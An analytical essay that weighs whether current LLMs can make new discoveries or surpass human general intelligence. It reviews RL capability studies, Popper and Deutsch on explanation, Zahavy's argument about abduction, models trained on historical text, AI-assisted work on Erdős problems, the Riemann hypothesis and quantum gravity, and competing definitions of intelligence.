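In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues compared how well base models and versions trained with reinforcement learning (RL) solved problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL versions did better with one attempt per problem, but as the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and then solved more problems. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. The RL versions also found solutions to which their base models already assigned fairly high probability. Yue and colleagues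 concluded that current RL methods make models more efficient at finding solutions they could already produce, but reduce the range of problems they can solve. Training on a stronger model's solutions did expand that range.

Aayush Karan and Yilun Du reached a similar view in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025). They sampled answers from base models, with no further training, in a way that favoured whole solutions to which the model assigned a high probability. This is somewhat like sampling at a low temperature, but it takes later steps into account when choosing earlier ones. On several standard tests, the base models then did about as well as versions trained with RL, and sometimes better.

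Critics of Yue's conclusion point out that a model can give the right answer without solving the problem. Every answer in the AIME mathematics competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would have a 23% chance of including the right one. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, using another language model to judge the reasoning. By that measure, the RL version stayed ahead of its base model as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues had read some solutions to hard problems and found sound reasoning for most of those problems, so lucky guesses explain only part of their result. Programming tests are also much harder to pass by luck.

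Other critics think the RL runs were too short or used the wrong problems. For *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model failed at every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, and small or absent where it was already good.

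Controlled experiments suggest how new abilities can arise. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, then used RL to train it on combinations of two operations. The model could then carry out longer combinations that it had never practised. Training on worked solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue (2025) found that RL extended what a model could do only when the problems were just beyond its ability and pretraining had supplied the basic skills. Both findings fit the fact that a model that never succeeds gets no signal about what success looks like.

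Part of the disagreement is about what it means to say a model "can" do something. A language model gives every possible string of tokens some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts any base model would eventually write any proof. But if the right proof is 1,000 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of one half, the proof will turn up about once in $10^{301}$ attempts, and it would be odd to say that the model can already prove the theorem. AlphaGo Zero's untrained network also gave some probability to every good move, and training still took it far beyond human play. So even if RL only makes rare successes common, a model trained with it isn't necessarily limited to what people can do.

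*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), by Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues, gives evidence that a system trained on human work can exceed it in a few narrow areas. The researchers took an open model from OpenAI and continued reinforcement learning on one unsolved or competitive problem at a time. The problems included mathematical bounds and programs for graphics processors, and some of the resulting programs ran up to twice as fast as the best earlier ones. Results were worse when the researchers drew the same number of attempts, 25,600, without changing the weights, so repeated sampling alone did not explain the gains. For every problem, a program gave each attempt a numerical score. In work that only people can judge, a model can't learn to prefer a better answer unless someone recognises that it is better, although people can often recognise a good solution they couldn't have found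 themselves.

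## Whether these systems can produce new explanations and discoveries

Yuksekgonul's system could improve because a program scored every attempt. Scientists often have no such score, since nobody knows in advance what a good theory will look like. Some philosophers argue that new knowledge starts as a guess, and that a machine that extracts patterns from records can't make such a guess, however complete the records are. If they are right, Herrmann-Pillath's conclusion about LLMs would hold even if all four of his reasons were wrong.

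### Conjecture and criticism

The philosopher of science Karl Popper once began a lecture to physics students in Vienna by telling them to take pencil and paper, observe carefully and write down what they observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe. Popper told the story to show that nobody observes without a question in mind. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), he argued that scientists guess theories rather than derive them from data, then work out what each theory forbids and look for it. A single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans could prove. Scientists keep the theories that have survived serious attempts to refute them, but may have to give up any of them later.

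The physicist David Deutsch adds in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that a good explanation must also be hard to vary. The Greeks explained winter by the grief of the goddess Demeter, whose daughter has to spend part of every year in the underworld. If they had learned that Australia has its summer during the Greek winter, they could have changed a detail and kept the myth. Astronomers explain winter by the tilt of the earth's axis, and they can't change this explanation to suit one country because the same tilt determines the seasons everywhere.

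Deutsch calls people universal explainers, who can in principle understand anything that can be explained. He argues that some computer program must be able to do what brains do, because brains obey the laws of physics and a computer can simulate any physical process. He doubts that anyone knows how to write that program. In remarks quoted in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that human thinking is mainly choosing motivations, rather than turning prompts into output.

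### Beliefs that run ahead of the data

In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), the management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg apply a similar idea to LLMs. They imagine a model trained on everything published by 1633, the year the Inquisition tried Galileo, and expect that its answers would have agreed with the majority against Galileo.

Felin and Holweg's main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte argued that no flying animal weighs much more than about fifty pounds, so a machine heavy enough to carry a person would never fly. The existing data supported him, but the Wright brothers believed otherwise. They divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and built a wind tunnel to get the measurements they lacked. Felin and Holweg call this mismatch between belief and existing evidence a data–belief asymmetry. The brothers used their belief to decide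 what new evidence to create.

This describes the Wrights well, but it leaves out everyone who held an unsupported belief and was wrong. Inventors of perpetual-motion machines were just as stubborn, but the Wrights tested their ideas and dropped the ones that failed. An LLM can easily supply unlikely ideas. If a user asks for ten ways in which LeConte might be mistaken, it will list ten, even if most of its training data supports him. Finding out which of them is right requires experiments, such as the Wrights' wind tunnel tests.

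### Guessing by machine

Popper himself compared the growth of knowledge to natural selection. He summed it up in a short scheme,

$$P_1 \to TT \to EE \to P_2,$$

in which a problem leads to a tentative theory, criticism eliminates its errors, and a new problem emerges. He thought that an amoeba and Einstein both work this way, except that Einstein goes looking for his errors. On this view, a program that generates candidates, tests them and keeps the best is doing a simple version of what scientists do. Even pretraining fits, since every prediction is a guess that the next token can contradict. If Popper was right that nobody learns by pure induction, engineers can't have built a machine that does.

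Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) is a clear example. An LLM proposes changes to a program, other software runs and scores the result, and the best programs become the starting point for further changes. One of its tasks was to find a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers) with as few multiplications as possible. The schoolbook method needs 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice reduces the number for 4×4 matrices to 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 for matrices of complex numbers, which anyone can check by multiplying out the terms.

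A follower of Deutsch can answer that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring function. AlphaEvolve couldn't flag the problem as badly posed, and its method didn't include an explanation of why 48 multiplications are enough. So the process involved conjecture and criticism but didn't produce an explanation.

### Einstein's elevator

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that LLMs lack abduction, the kind of reasoning that forms a hypothesis to explain the facts. He takes the terms abduction, deduction and induction from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Suppose damp labels jam a dairy's bottling line. Deduction applies this rule to a case, so if the labels are damp this morning, the line will jam. Induction infers the rule from many mornings of damp labels and jams. Abduction starts from a jam and hypothesizes that the labels are probably damp,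 which would explain it.

Abduction can also mean inventing a rule that nobody has thought of. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that LLMs can choose the most likely of several known explanations, as a doctor does when diagnosing symptoms. He denies that they can invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words.

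His case study is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. In 1907 Einstein realised that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. He later imagined a physicist in a closed elevator that accelerates through empty space. If the physicist lets go of a stone and a feather, the floor rushes up to meet both at the same moment, so they seem to fall together, just as they would on earth without air. Einstein concluded that, within a small region, gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable. This is the equivalence principle, and it explained an old coincidence. In Newton's theory, a falling body obeys

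$$m_i\,a = m_g\,g,$$

where $m_i$ is its resistance to being accelerated, $m_g$ the mass on which gravity pulls, $a$ its acceleration and $g$ the strength of gravity. All bodies fall alike only if the two masses are equal. Experiments had confirmed that to about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory gave no reason for it.

Zahavy argues that Einstein can't have reached general relativity by induction, because Newton's theory fitted the data almost perfectly. The one known anomaly was a drift in Mercury's orbit of about 43 arcseconds a century, according to Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026). That is less than one part in ten million of the angle Mercury travels in that time. Training changes a neural network in proportion to its error, and here there was hardly any error to correct. Astronomers tried to explain the drift by a hidden planet, Vulcan,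 and Zahavy thinks an AI trained to fit the data might have proposed a similar fix.

Einstein could not deduce the principle either, because it was one of his premises. Zahavy concedes that a modern LLM given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory. It might even have caught the mistake that delayed Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann for two years, their rejection of nearly correct equations. But an LLM would still have to come up with the premises. Zahavy thinks Einstein did so by imagining what falling feels like, and that an LLM can't do this because it has never felt anything.

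### Where the argument is weak

Zahavy's point about missing errors applies to a network that predicts the positions of planets. An LLM also learns from what physicists write, and in 1907 their theories contradicted one another. Special relativity implied that no influence travels faster than light, while Newton's gravity acted instantly at any distance. Zahavy grants that an AI could detect an inconsistency in the physics of the time, much as it finds a bug in code, but says that this is different from finding the repair. The two are different, but detecting a contradiction still helps in the search for a repair, because each proposal can be tested by whether it removes the contradiction.

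It is also doubtful that the elevator depends on sensation. Suppose a ray of light crosses an elevator of width $w$ that accelerates at rate $a$. While the light is crossing, the floor gains

$$d = \tfrac12\,a\left(\frac{w}{c}\right)^2,$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, so to the physicist inside the ray seems to bend downwards by $d$. If gravity and acceleration are equivalent, gravity must bend light too. For an elevator three metres wide and an acceleration equal to earth's gravity, $d$ is about $5 \times 10^{-16}$ metres, less than the width of a proton. Nobody could feel that. Einstein may have needed the feeling of falling to think of the principle, but the unexplained equality of the two masses was in the textbooks, and a reader could have asked about it.

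*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) reports another objection, from a reply to Zahavy by Zheng-Xin. The physicist Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction, starting from special relativity and quantum field theory, so bodily imagination may be sufficient for such a discovery but not necessary. However, the example is weakened because quantum field theory didn't exist in 1915 and Feynman already knew the answer he was aiming for.

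Other critics object to how LLMs reach their results rather than to the results themselves. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that LLMs have absorbed the patterns of abduction in human writing, so their output resembles abduction but isn't the same thing. That may be true, but a hypothesis produced this way would still be useful if it survived testing.

Tests of this ability are still narrow. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* cites a test by Sun and Saparov in which models formed good hypotheses about simple invented worlds but much worse ones as the worlds grew more complex. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) used 259 problems to test whether 14 models could abandon their usual answer when the stated conditions ruled it out. Several could, but the researchers supplied the conditions, whereas Einstein had to work out for himself which conditions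 a theory of gravity should meet.

Zahavy's proposed remedy also limits how far his argument supports Herrmann-Pillath's. He wants to give AI systems simulated worlds to act in, such as DeepMind's Genie, so that a system could cut the elevator's cable and see what happens. He doesn't say they need hormones or a human body. If he is right, engineers could remove the obstacle by adding a simulator to an LLM-based system.

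### Models trained only on the past

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of whether AI systems can make new discoveries. According to El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026), developers would train a model on all human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it discovers general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis expects an AI system to pass within a decade.

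Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, and by 1911 he had used it to predict that gravity bends light. A model with a 1911 cut-off could therefore read about the equivalence principle. It would still have to find the right mathematics, but Zahavy concedes that an LLM might do that part. A test of his claim would need a cut-off before 1907.

Several groups have trained models on old texts. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a model with 1.2 billion weights using only texts from 1800 to 1875. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) gives the sizes of two others, Ranke-4B and TypewriterLM. The Decoder describes the largest of these models, Talkie, in *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*.

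| Model | Texts end | Weights | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | various dates, 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion |
| TypewriterLM | before 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion |
| Talkie | end of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion |

The published results mostly concern what these models know and how they write, not new physics. When Grigorian and Yaghoobian asked their model to explain a computer, it described a "hypertrophied lung". This was a guess of a sort, but the model had no way to find out that it was wrong. Talkie predicted that steamships would link London and New York in ten days in 2026, and that a second world war was unlikely. Its developers also measured its surprise at nearly 5,000 historical events. The surprise rose steeply for events after 1930, peaked for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

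Later knowledge still leaks into training. A book from 1925 may have a preface from 1960, and library catalogues contain wrong dates. Talkie's developers filtered their data with a classifier, but the model still contained information about Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the United Nations. They also used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to score its answers in reinforcement learning, which can also introduce later knowledge.

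*A Language Model from 1913* (2026), the paper on TypewriterLM, describes a test for leaks that uses 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. If a model can recall an event from after its cut-off, later information has leaked into its training data. The test can't catch every leak, because a model may have learned about an earlier event from a later account. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a modern LLM to ignore what it knows doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, so such instructions are no substitute for training a new model.

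If one of these models produced relativity, sceptics could reasonably suspect that later text had leaked into its training data. A failure would be only weak evidence that language models can't make such discoveries. Talkie learned from less than a hundredth as much text as Meta's Behemoth, and much of that text was damaged. In its developers' experiments, models trained on text from ordinary scanning software reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. The human baseline is also low, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 failed Hassabis's test.

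Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested in March 2025 that researchers test models on recent discoveries that the models can't yet know about. Open problems are a stricter test, since there should be no known answer that could leak into the training data.

### Open problems in mathematics

A problem listed as open may already have a published solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed.

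The next claim, which held up better, came in November 2025, when the company Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had solved Erdős problem 124 in six hours. Software verified the proof, but Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) reports Bloom's objection that the problem has two versions and the system had solved the easier one. The mathematician Terence Tao explained that Erdős had left out a condition in two of his papers, which made the problem follow from a known result. People had overlooked this for years.

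Progress since then has been fast. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), a DeepMind system solved nine Erdős problems, two of which had been open for 56 years. Epoch AI's figures are a useful check on such lists because they also include failures. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved two of Epoch AI's 68 open Erdős problems within a fixed budget.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI then released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, more than anyone could check quickly, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a day later OpenAI withdrew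 three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

By late November, about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The other results depend on human readers to check them. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found seven relevant, only one of which had been verified in Lean. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some serious errors. He wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, a kind of record that human researchers tend to keep to themselves.

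### The Riemann hypothesis

The strongest evidence came six weeks later. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

and which mathematicians extend to almost all complex numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from some well-understood zeros at negative even numbers, the function is zero only at points whose real part is ½. This is equivalent to a statement about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$, and $\mathrm{li}(x)$ is a standard estimate of it, the hypothesis implies that

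$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

for every $x$ from 2,657 upwards. There are 78,498 primes below a million, for example. The estimate is too high by about 130, well within the limit of 550. Computers could confirm such cases one by one, but nobody could prove that the limit always holds.

Levent Alpöge and Claude produced the proof that Musk and LeCun argued about. Alpöge released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean code, with a four-page note instead of a paper. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the next day, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its main mathematics library, endorsed a statement that the proof is correct.

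Proof-checking software can accept code that proves the wrong statement or assumes what it should prove. The people checking the proof therefore used two tools to compare Alpöge's statement with the definition of the hypothesis already in the library. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) describes Sutherland's own check at MIT, in which all 175,187 files compiled, the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and independently written checkers also accepted the proof. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

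People had posed this problem, and Alpöge directed the search. But he says Claude far outpaced him near the end, and he doesn't yet understand every argument in the proof. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) credits Claude with important ideas for combining existing methods into a new approach.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes Tao as saying in March that a proof would probably need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If HeadTopics is right, Claude helped find a connection. That would be hard to call recall, since no accepted proof existed. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier, but they are still working through it.

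It is less clear whether the proof explains anything. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. He also noted that no person fully understands it yet. Rubinstein has published a draft guide to the methods. If mathematicians can turn the code into an argument that shows *why* the zeros lie on a line, they will have translated an explanation the proof already contained.

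Zahavy designed his proposal for physics, but he says that the need for a jump is universal. Riemann's problem came with its axioms and its goal, so on Zahavy's terms the proof could count as deduction. That defence leaves a great deal that LLMs could still do. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) describes four ways mathematicians arrive at new ideas, and leaves open whether all of them are abduction.

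### New theories in physics

Some problems in physics are close to mathematics. In early 2026 the Harvard physicist Andrew Strominger brought OpenAI a question about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. He had picked a question that he could state clearly but that a joint effort had failed to answer. GPT-5.2 pro proposed an answer, and an internal model proved it after running for 12 hours. Four physicists then spent a week analyzing the solution, checking it by hand and writing it up, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026). They could check it by hand because it followed from a theory that physicists already accept.

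Physicists can't settle a new theory this way because, as Science 2.0 points out, a mathematically perfect theory may describe a universe other than ours. General relativity predicted that the sun's gravity bends starlight by twice the Newtonian figure, and astronomers had to wait for an eclipse in 1919 to test this prediction.

OpenAI's Sam Altman once asked Deutsch whether he would be convinced if a future model solved quantum gravity, the unsolved problem of uniting general relativity with quantum mechanics, and could explain why it chose that problem and how it reached the solution. Deutsch said he would.

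On 25 November 2026 Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, posted a proposal he had developed with GPT-6 Astra over several months, using about 400 million tokens. He gets a finite answer for a process involving two gravitons, the hypothetical quanta of gravity, where the usual approximation gives infinity. He also recovers the known formula for the entropy of a black hole, $S = A/4$, where $A$ is the area of its horizon in the natural units of quantum gravity.

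The proposal has gaps, some of which it acknowledges. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* notes that the proposal leaves out matter, relies on a plausible but unproved step, and predicts nothing that anyone can measure at present. A critic discussed in *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026) adds that Chandrasekaran assumes a basic symmetry of general relativity without showing that a consistent theory with that symmetry exists.

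Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* collects the first reactions to the paper. Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London says the paper solves none of the serious problems. He favours a rival theory, but he also had Claude review the paper, and Claude identified more than ten problems. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia, calls the paper worthless and a publicity stunt. Nirmalya Kajuri notes that the work in it would once have taken years.

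This falls well short of what Deutsch accepted as proof. Nobody has confirmed the theory, and Chandrasekaran, not the model, chose the problem and made what Zahavy calls the jump. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports that in Chandrasekaran's division of such work, the scientist picks the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges which results matter, while the AI agents develop calculations, explore alternatives and revise arguments.

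Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist visiting OpenAI, worked in much the same way on the long-standing problem of how to precisely define part of the standard theory of particles. In a statement Woit quotes in *AI and Chiral Fermions*, Craig says he proposed the strategy, refined it with Astra and outside experts, and ended up with a proof led by Astra. He had apparently never published in that specialty before. So the models already let physicists pursue ideas they lack the mathematics to develop alone, but there is still no clear case of a model proposing a physical theory that an experiment then confirmed.

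### Evidence from the laboratory and the archive

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. *The New York Times* then reported, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. A similar dispute followed OpenAI's September announcement of a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Alpöge and a colleague, Tristan Buckmaster, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. When researchers give a model their unpublished work, a correct result no longer shows who had the idea, even if Lean has certified the proof.

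A historian's discovery was easier to check. Mark Humphries asked GPT-6.2 Astra who had made an unsigned 1808 sketchbook in a Yale library. It named a French aristocrat and located a travel journal of his, cited in a 2014 dissertation. Humphries then confirmed the match by comparing the handwriting and the descriptions of the journey, as IO+ reports. The evidence already existed, but someone had to think of combining it.

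Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, claim that LLMs face a hard limit and can't produce valid scientific data for a task that lies outside the range of their training examples, needs causal reasoning that the training data doesn't encode, or depends on later information. To test this, they had an LLM write programs that generate readings for a short circuit containing diodes, and compared the output with real measurements.

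The invented readings were far more consistent than the real ones. Voltage divided by current matched the stated resistance to within about $5 \times 10^{-17}$ ohms, the computer's rounding error, because the program had calculated one quantity from the others. In the real experiment, where the instruments added noise, the mismatch was about 0.006 ohms. When Kimuya and colleagues gave the model the full experimental procedure, it still put every reading in the wrong voltage range.

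This is a useful warning against replacing measurements with an LLM's output, but it is weak evidence about whether LLMs can make discoveries, because scientists also rely on real measurements. An engineer who had never run the circuit would also get details wrong, and would be expected to measure it.

Another problem is that the definition of the horizon counts too many tasks as new. It counts a task as new if the task lies outside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents that contains every example. Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun showed in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that when data have more than about a hundred dimensions, new examples almost never fall inside that region. By this standard, networks go beyond their training data nearly every time they classify an ordinary photograph.

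### Choosing what to work on

Wolf thinks AI developers measure the wrong thing. Their tests reward a model for answering other people's questions, while breakthroughs tend to come from people who question what everyone else takes for granted. He wants tests of whether a model can challenge its training data or ask a question that opens up a new line of research.

Models may have begun to pose their own questions. Some of the 722 manuscripts answer questions so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians suspect the model thought of them, rather than anyone at OpenAI. OpenAI did not reply when *Scientific American* asked, according to Infobae. DeepMind's AlphaProof already invents variations of a problem and practises on them, but Zahavy points out that it does so within fixed rules. Inventing questions is easy, but Buzzard's figure of seven out of thirty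 suggests that picking ones that matter to other mathematicians is harder.

Machine learning research tests these systems more fully because an agent can run the experiments as well as plan them. Early attempts often failed because of engineering problems. IO+ reports that in an independent evaluation of the AI Scientist, a Sakana AI system that writes entire papers, 42% of the experiments failed because of coding errors.

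By July 2026 that obstacle had shrunk. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar result.

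Two papers is a very small sample, and the judges had answered the same questions themselves, which may have made them harder to please. Newer models have also come out since. Still, the failure was in deciding whether a result is sound and worth having, which is where Chandrasekaran says he needs human judgement. Developers will find it harder to train models in that judgement than in proof, because researchers may need years to find out whether a question was worth asking, while one of Sutherland's checkers accepted all of Alpöge's code in just over three minutes.

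## From limits on knowledge to limits on intelligence

Suppose that developers never manage to teach AI systems which questions are worth asking, and that all four of Herrmann-Pillath's reasons are also correct. His conclusion would still need one more step. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. People have some knowledge that AI systems of the current kind cannot acquire.
2. Without that knowledge, no system can outperform people across the wide range of tasks that general intelligence covers.
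3. Therefore, no AI system of the current kind can surpass human general intelligence.

Herrmann-Pillath gives four arguments that a system can't acquire some kinds of knowledge, but no argument that it needs this knowledge to outperform people. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Isaac Newton explained the tides even though he may never have seen the sea and any fisherman knew things about it that he didn't.

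### Why one gap might matter

The best argument for the missing premise is that most real work combines several abilities. Suppose a job has ten steps, and a system does nine of them perfectly but succeeds at the other only one time in ten. It then finishes the job only one time in ten, and can improve that rate only by getting better at the step it usually fails.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) draws a similar lesson from human intelligence tests. A person's overall score reflects adequate reasoning, memory, perception and so on, and an extreme weakness in any one usually causes serious difficulties in life. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. They scored two OpenAI models on ten abilities, each worth ten points.

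| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Adding up the points lets GPT-5's mathematics make up for its missing memory. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, doesn't allow this, and a single zero brings the result to zero. If GPT-5 had earned one point for storing new memories, its geometric mean would have been

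$$\sqrt[10]{9 \times 10 \times 10 \times 7 \times 4 \times 1 \times 4 \times 4 \times 6 \times 3} \approx 4.9,$$

or 49%, against 58% by addition. The missing premise is much more plausible if abilities multiply than if they add.

The case of Henry Molaison suggests that both views are partly right. In 1953 a surgeon removed part of his brain to treat his epilepsy, and from then on he could form almost no lasting memories of events. He could still reason, and William Scoville and Brenda Milner reported in 1957 that he scored 112 on an intelligence test, where the average is 100. But his memory loss left him unable to hold a job, and he needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life.

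An AI system has more ways round such a gap than Molaison had, because its developers can use a long context in place of lasting memory and search in place of reliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they are inefficient, hide the underlying weakness and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. This is a serious criticism of the substitutes available in 2025, but Herrmann-Pillath has to show that no substitute could ever be good enough.

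The gaps in his own examples also seem unlikely to limit a model's general intelligence. Few kinds of task seem to depend on knowing who is married to whom, or what one guitarist's fingers do. Most of the gaps he describes are small and numerous, and each affects only a few tasks. But nearly every long job requires the ability to keep learning from experience, so his conclusion is strongest where it depends on that ability.

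### Three ways to define intelligence

Whether a gap in knowledge counts as a gap in intelligence also depends on the definition. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be a maze, a game or an office, as long as a computer program could simulate it. An agent $\pi$ receives the score

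$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu},$$

where $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20.

This definition doesn't require any particular piece of knowledge. A system that lacked something people know would lose reward wherever that knowledge was useful, but could make up the loss elsewhere. The loss would also be tiny, because the definition gives less weight to environments that take longer programs to simulate, and a program that simulated a dairy or a dinner party would be enormously long. The definition is therefore about as unfavourable to Herrmann-Pillath's argument as a definition can be. But it gives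 almost no weight to most of what people care about, which is a good reason to doubt that it captures what they mean by intelligence. Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, objects to measuring intelligence by performance at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can buy almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. Without the details, his formula averages this ratio over many tasks:

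$$\frac{\text{how far the task differs from what the system has met before}}{\text{built-in knowledge} + \text{experience}}.$$

Suppose the dairy installs a new bottling line, and a veteran and an apprentice each get it running smoothly in two weeks. Chollet would rate the apprentice as more intelligent because she knew less at the start. By his standard, missing records don't make a system less intelligent. If two systems learned equally well, the one that had seen less would score higher.

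Chollet's definition still gives people an advantage over LLMs, which need far more text than anyone could read. GPT-6 Astra picked up the rules of unfamiliar games quickly, but only after a great deal of training, which would lower its score under Chollet's formula. A critic who adopts this definition therefore has a good argument about how LLMs learn, but it doesn't show that there are things they will never know.

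Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by finding which test scores tend to rise and fall together. The general knowledge they test is what most well-educated people have come across, so knowledge of the marriage or the bottling line doesn't count. They also leave out touch and motor skills, including those of the guitarist and the roofer, because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its "actuators or sensors".

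The zero for storing new memories is almost the only part of Herrmann-Pillath's case that holds under this definition, but it is enough to keep GPT-5 from qualifying as a general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the systems researchers tested in 2025 fail because the definition requires them to match humans across the whole range of abilities. Developers have released several generations of models since, so the scores are out of date.

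Herrmann-Pillath could fairly object that anyone who leaves the body out of a definition of intelligence has assumed that the mind can do without it. But requiring a human body would mean assuming the opposite just as arbitrarily.

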